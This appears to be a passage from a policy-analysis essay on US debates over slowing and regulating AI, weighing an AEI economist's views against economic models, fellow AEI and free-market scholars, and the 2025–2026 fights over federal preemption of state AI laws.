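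Gans, an economist who also worries that regulation will delay AI, disputes the assumption that people learn about harms just by waiting, arguing that many harms come to light only when people use the technology. In a simple version of Gans's two-period model, AI yields a benefit of 1 in each period, but if it proves harmful it also does damage of 3, and the second period counts 90% as much as the first. If society cannot learn about the harm, it should adopt AI only if the probability of harm is below 33%. If adoption reveals the harm and society can then reverse course, it should adopt fully at any probability up to 49%, because the first period serves as an experiment. The threshold for full adoption falls to about 21% if society cannot reverse course.

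Gans gives Strain a better argument than his own, namely that early adoption can be the quickest way to find out which rules are needed. But this argument holds only if governments can undo or limit the harm afterwards. A bank can drop a bad lending algorithm in a month, but Acemoglu and Lensman doubt that schools could stop students from using chatbots, even if it became clear that chatbots were harming their learning.

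Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine the two kinds of learning. They propose that the regulator cap how far a company may scale up a technology in each period and adjust the cap as evidence comes in. Below the cap, the company chooses its own pace. The company may know more than the regulator and may care too little about harm to others. If such a company still goes slower than the cap allows, its reason is probably good for everyone else too, so the regulator need not push it to go faster. They prove that this policy gives society the best guaranteed result across all the ways the company might learn and all the degrees of recklessness the model allows.

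In hindsight, they consider the pause letter premature, as Strain would, since more powerful systems had not caused significant harm by June 2026 and scaling them up had taught people a great deal. But their general result weakens his case because it makes a limit on speed a sensible tool in principle. They don't settle where the limit should be or how to enforce it, and a limit set too low could slow growth as much as Strain fears.

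### Can government steer technology?

Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who shared a Nobel prize, object to taking technology as given. In their 2023 book *Power and Progress*, they argue that new technology does not automatically benefit workers, and that companies and governments choose whether it mainly replaces people or makes them more useful. With David Autor, another MIT economist, they have since proposed that government encourage "pro-worker" AI, meaning AI that makes human skill and expertise more valuable. Conversable Economist's *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker?* (2026) describes a proposal of this kind, with examples of tools for teachers, patent examiners and electricians' assistants. The proposal's supporters worry that business habits and incentives favor replacing people. They also point out that government already shapes technology, citing a 2009 law that used payments and penalties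 to get American hospitals to adopt electronic health records much faster.

*The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), a reply on AEI's blog, draws on Gans, who finds a contradiction in the definition of pro-worker AI. Expertise commands high pay partly because it is scarce. Universal schooling spread literacy to millions of workers but reduced the premium that the literate few had earned, so even schooling has mixed effects by this definition. The post also argues that officials cannot foresee what a technology will do to jobs. Cash machines seemed likely to replace bank tellers, but they made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and moved tellers into customer service. Finally, the post questions which market failure steering AI is supposed to fix, since the failure is less obvious for AI and jobs than it was for pollution, where companies did not pay for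 the damage.

*AI: To Steer or Not To Steer*, from the Washington think tank Economic Innovation Group, agrees that steering AI is very difficult and risky. It adds that officials who award research grants do not normally ask how an invention will affect the demand for labor.

The health-records law shows that government can influence technological change, because it altered how quickly hospitals adopted the technology. But speeding up the adoption of one well-understood product is much easier than predicting which AI tools will raise wages ten years from now, so AEI's post is more convincing on jobs. Its question about market failure does have a good answer for dangerous uses of AI, however. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies adopt the technology too fast because, like factories that pollute, they don't bear all the harm they cause. Someone can therefore reject pro-worker AI as unworkable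 and still want government to slow the riskiest applications.

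## Where does he stand among AEI scholars and the American right?

AEI takes no institutional positions, as Strain noted in his November 2023 statement to the Senate, so he isn't bound by what his colleagues write. Most AEI scholars who have written about slowing AI dislike the idea as much as he does. They disagree more about what the law should cover and whether government can do much for workers who lose their jobs.

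### Slowing development

AEI's *Stop the AI Pause* (2023) appeared on April 6, ten days before Diplomatic Courier ran Strain's reply to the same letter. AEI senior fellow Brent Orrell wrote it with Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and Chris Meserole of Brookings. Like Strain, they warned that a one-sided halt would help China. They recalled that the Soviet Union ignored a Cold War treaty against biological weapons and raced ahead with its own program. The example shows that a rival may cheat, but not that restraint was a mistake, since the United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty, and never resumed making them.

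The three usefully went further than Strain by naming the laws they thought could manage AI without a pause. They wrote that civil rights law, consumer protection rules, agencies' power to recall defective products and industry-specific regulation already apply to algorithms, and that government could add new tools as "actual, rather than anticipated, problems arise." Their medical argument was weaker. They described the letter as a call to freeze AI research and deployment, and pointed to work at the Cleveland Clinic on detecting strokes and cancers early. But the letter asked labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, which would not have affected most of that work.

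By September 2026, the heads of AI companies were themselves asking for a slowdown. In *Should Governments Regulate an AI Model Development Slowdown?* (2026), Bronwyn Howell, who writes about technology regulation for AEI, argued that AI leaders should "look within for solutions" and stop passing the problem to politicians. Howell objected to government running a slowdown, but apparently not to a company choosing to slow its own research. Strain's objection in 2023 was broader, since he also opposed a voluntary pause. His last known statement on regulation, in April 2026, came before the companies took up the idea.

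Some people want a permanent ban on "superintelligence," meaning AI far more capable than any human. In *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement*, Pethokoukis (2026) called such demands inevitable because people across the political spectrum dislike the risk and disruption of technology-driven capitalism. He added in his newsletter that the interests now warning of extinction from AI are the ones that demanded social upheaval over climate change, though he considers carbon pollution a real problem. Dislike of risk may explain why a ban appeals to some people, but they could still be right about the danger. Strain, by contrast, addressed the risk itself, which he called tiny. He has not discussed a permanent ban, but he would presumably oppose it, since he rejected a six-month pause.

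Hal Brands is an exception at AEI, since he thinks the United States can slow down and stay ahead of China. Phil Gramm, an economist and former Republican senator, trusts the economic system that produced the American lead. He and Brian Gross argue in AEI's *American Exceptionalism Will Win AI* (2026), which ran in The Wall Street Journal in November, that the country can strengthen its position by preserving economic freedom, individual initiative, competitive markets and access to the world's best talent. Strain would probably agree with all of that, but it doesn't settle much about AI, because the same system has long required companies to get approval for new drugs and aircraft.

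### What the law should cover

*As Congress Releases the AI Regulatory Hounds, A Reminder* (2025) takes the most radical view of regulation at AEI, arguing that neither Congress nor the states should regulate AI as such. It argues that the law should be technology-neutral, punishing a wrong in the same way whatever tool caused it. For example, killing people is already illegal, whether the killer uses a hammer or a machine that runs AI.

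Part of the argument is about definitions. Colorado's law covers any machine-based system that "infers from the inputs the system receives how to generate outputs," if those outputs can influence physical or virtual environments. The author challenges readers to exclude an ordinary light switch from that definition. The example is a stretch, since a switch infers nothing, but plenty of ordinary software would be harder to exclude. It is reasonable to worry that such a law could cover every decision made with a computer.

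Strain's 2023 formula is less sweeping. A rule about how people use AI still requires someone to define AI before enforcing it, so the objection in the July 2025 post would apply here too. In hiring, Strain's formula allows a rule written for AI, whereas a technology-neutral system would rely on the general ban on discrimination. The general ban is simpler and will not go out of date. But an applicant rejected by software may never learn enough to bring a case, and a disclosure rule written for AI could help.

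In the December 2026 post on frontier models and the industries that use them, Howell argues that frontier developers can't manage the risks alone and shouldn't have to. The September post left the pace of research to the labs, so Howell seems to want the labs to govern their own development and other parties to share responsibility for what happens once businesses start using the models. That view of shared responsibility is close to Strain's.

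Outside AEI, Thierer has developed the argument based on the 1990s that Strain made briefly in his podcast interview. In testimony to the House, Thierer asked whether AI would be "born free" or "born inside a regulatory cage." He credited the bipartisan laws of the 1990s with helping to create a digital economy that paid $1.3 trillion in compensation in 2022 and accounted for 8.9 million jobs. He usually contrasts this with Europe, which regulated online business more heavily and has produced few of the largest internet companies. The comparison is suggestive, but regulation can't explain the whole gap, because European start-ups also face many languages and have less venture capital.

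Thierer does want Congress to act. *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* cites the Telecommunications Act of 1996 and the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 as precedents for a national framework of uniform AI rules. The 1998 law is the closer match for today's dispute because it stopped states from taxing internet access. But it was narrow, and states could still prosecute fraud and protect consumers online.

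Juan Londono, a technology policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, also denies that a light touch means doing nothing. In a 2026 commentary for the Washington Examiner, he defined a light touch as avoiding rigid rules that could stifle the technology before people understand its benefits. He warned that if the Trump administration abandoned this approach now, it would probably adopt even harsher rules once more powerful models arrived.

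Social conservatives have a different complaint. *Beyond Safetyism*, an August 2025 essay in American Affairs, argues that warnings of extinction and mass unemployment are too speculative to produce serious policy. It starts with harms that people can already see, such as students who let chatbots do their homework, chatbots that state falsehoods confidently, and users who become emotionally dependent on an AI companion. The essay traces most of these harms to companies designing chatbots to seem human, not to the models' underlying capabilities. Even a superintelligent system could, in principle, answer through an interface as plain as an old command line.

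The author then proposes an age limit. Minors could use generative AI only with the consent and supervision of a parent, or of a teacher in class, and lawmakers would relax the limit for companies that showed their products were suitable for children. The author notes that OpenAI already required parental consent for users aged 13 to 18, but its sign-up took about twenty seconds and had no way of checking. The author sees little danger to American competitiveness, since medical research and industrial automation don't depend on teenage users, but concedes that an age limit would do nothing about rogue models, cyberattacks or lost jobs.

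An age limit is a rule about use, so Strain's 2023 formula permits it. He has not endorsed one, although the passage he quoted from Trump's executive order called for protecting children. A rule about how human a chatbot may seem falls somewhere between the two kinds of regulation Strain distinguishes, because it binds the developer but doesn't limit how capable the model can become. Not everyone at AEI would welcome age limits. Howell has criticized age limits for social media and likened Australia's approach to Prohibition.

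### Help for displaced workers

Strain's clearest disagreement with a colleague is with Gramm, over the safety net. In *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, Gramm and Michael Solon, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, another conservative think tank, reject what they describe as a consensus for massive new training programs, unemployment assistance, income supplements and even a guaranteed minimum income. They argue that earlier efforts to cushion such transitions did little for the workers concerned and raised the cost for everyone else. They say the gains from creative destruction come from moving labor and capital quickly out of work that technology has made unprofitable and into something better, and that aid that leaves people idle delays this move.

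Strain rejects a universal basic income because he shares the worry about idleness. That position is common at AEI, where Matt Weidinger dismissed talk of "vast new work-free benefits" in July 2026, according to AEI's summary. But Strain also supports a safety net and has suggested larger earnings subsidies and more training.

Gramm and Solon's objection about idleness is weak against an earnings subsidy, which goes only to people with jobs. Their point about past failures is a more serious problem for Strain's training proposals. He would need to show that teaching displaced workers to use AI will succeed where, on their account, earlier programs failed.

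Gramm and Strain also draw different lessons from the same history. In an April 2026 lecture at Washington University in St. Louis, Gramm compared AI to the Industrial Revolution and predicted that the economy would benefit, according to Student Life's *Phil Gramm draws parallels between the Industrial Revolution and the AI boom* (2026). A month earlier, Strain had acknowledged that British workers waited a long time to share in the gains, so his case for rapid growth depends on the kind of safety net that Gramm doesn't want to expand.

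The American Affairs author makes a conservative case for concern on political rather than economic grounds. The author argues that AI threatens white-collar jobs in particular, and that large numbers of young, educated people without work have often preceded revolutions, most recently in the Arab Spring.

### The fight over preemption

Strain sides with the White House on federal preemption of state AI laws. The fight began in 2025, when House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into Trump's budget package, the One Big Beautiful Bill. To fit the Senate's budget rules, a later version withheld federal money from states that regulated AI instead of banning the laws outright. The Senate removed the provision on July 1 by 99 votes to 1, after a backlash from social conservatives and defenders of states' rights.

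AEI's July 2025 post came from an author who had been in the "mushy middle." The author wrote that uneven state rules for products sold nationwide are inefficient, but that moving power to a more distant government is usually unwise. A federal AI law would also be slower to change with experience. Strain weighed neither objection in his April 2026 post.

Republicans kept trying to preempt state AI laws. In September 2025 Senator Ted Cruz released a light-touch framework that could override state rules, along with a bill for a regulatory sandbox, according to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025). Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republican lawmakers were circulating preemption language again by November. The AI Now Institute, which campaigns against preemption, says they considered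 attaching it to the annual defense bill. That attempt also failed, and in December Trump issued the executive order that Strain later praised.

An executive order can't repeal a state law, as Mike Masnick pointed out in Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025). The administration still needed Congress, and on March 20, 2026, it sent lawmakers seven recommendations, including one to preempt state AI laws, according to Free State Foundation's *White House to Congress* (2026). The administration also opposed a new federal body to write AI rules and preferred sandboxes and oversight by existing agencies, as the free-market James Madison Institute noted with approval.

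In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 300-page draft bill that would override state laws related to AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft's focus on development is close to Strain's old distinction between development and use, and it appears to leave states some room to regulate use. But in April Strain had written that states should not regulate AI, without making an exception for use. He has not said whether he would accept the narrower version.

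Meanwhile, states kept legislating on AI, and ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) described them in June as increasingly doing what Trump had warned them against. In August, a Fortune opinion piece (2026) disputed the premise of Strain's argument. It argued that fear of a patchwork of state laws "bears little resemblance to reality" because the states that have acted are in effect setting national standards. California's SB 53, for example, requires frontier developers to disclose safety information and report incidents, and protects whistleblowers.

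That answer works well where a few large developers can follow California's rules everywhere, because they then face nearly a single standard. It works less well for the many businesses that only use AI. An employer that screens applicants with AI in several states would gain nothing from SB 53 and would still have to deal with laws like Colorado's.

### After the midterms

Republicans had begun to disagree openly about frontier models before the November 2026 elections. *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) reported that John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said of these models in September, "Guardrails there make sense to me," while Trump saw no role for Congress. Trump has since softened a little. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails," provided they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters. Two weeks later, Bloomberg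 reported, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation." The administration still wants national rules to replace state ones, and wants as few rules as possible.

Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects many members to want heavy-handed rules but notes that any bill must survive Trump's veto. He sees an opening for a light-touch law that deals with the main concerns without sacrificing innovation. A month earlier, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026) insisted that any federal framework override state law, arguing that a patchwork of state laws is costly and confusing.

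Some people who want much stronger regulation also want Congress to take charge. Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid*, call for decisive federal rather than state action to control a technology central to national security. Others would keep the states involved. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move toward preemption since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

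The election makes Strain's position harder to hold without more detail. When he wrote in April, Republicans controlled Congress, and a national standard could plausibly have meant very few rules. A Democratic Congress may agree to override state laws only in exchange for real duties on frontier developers. Strain would then have to choose between ending the patchwork of state laws and opposing regulation of AI development, and he has not said which matters more to him.
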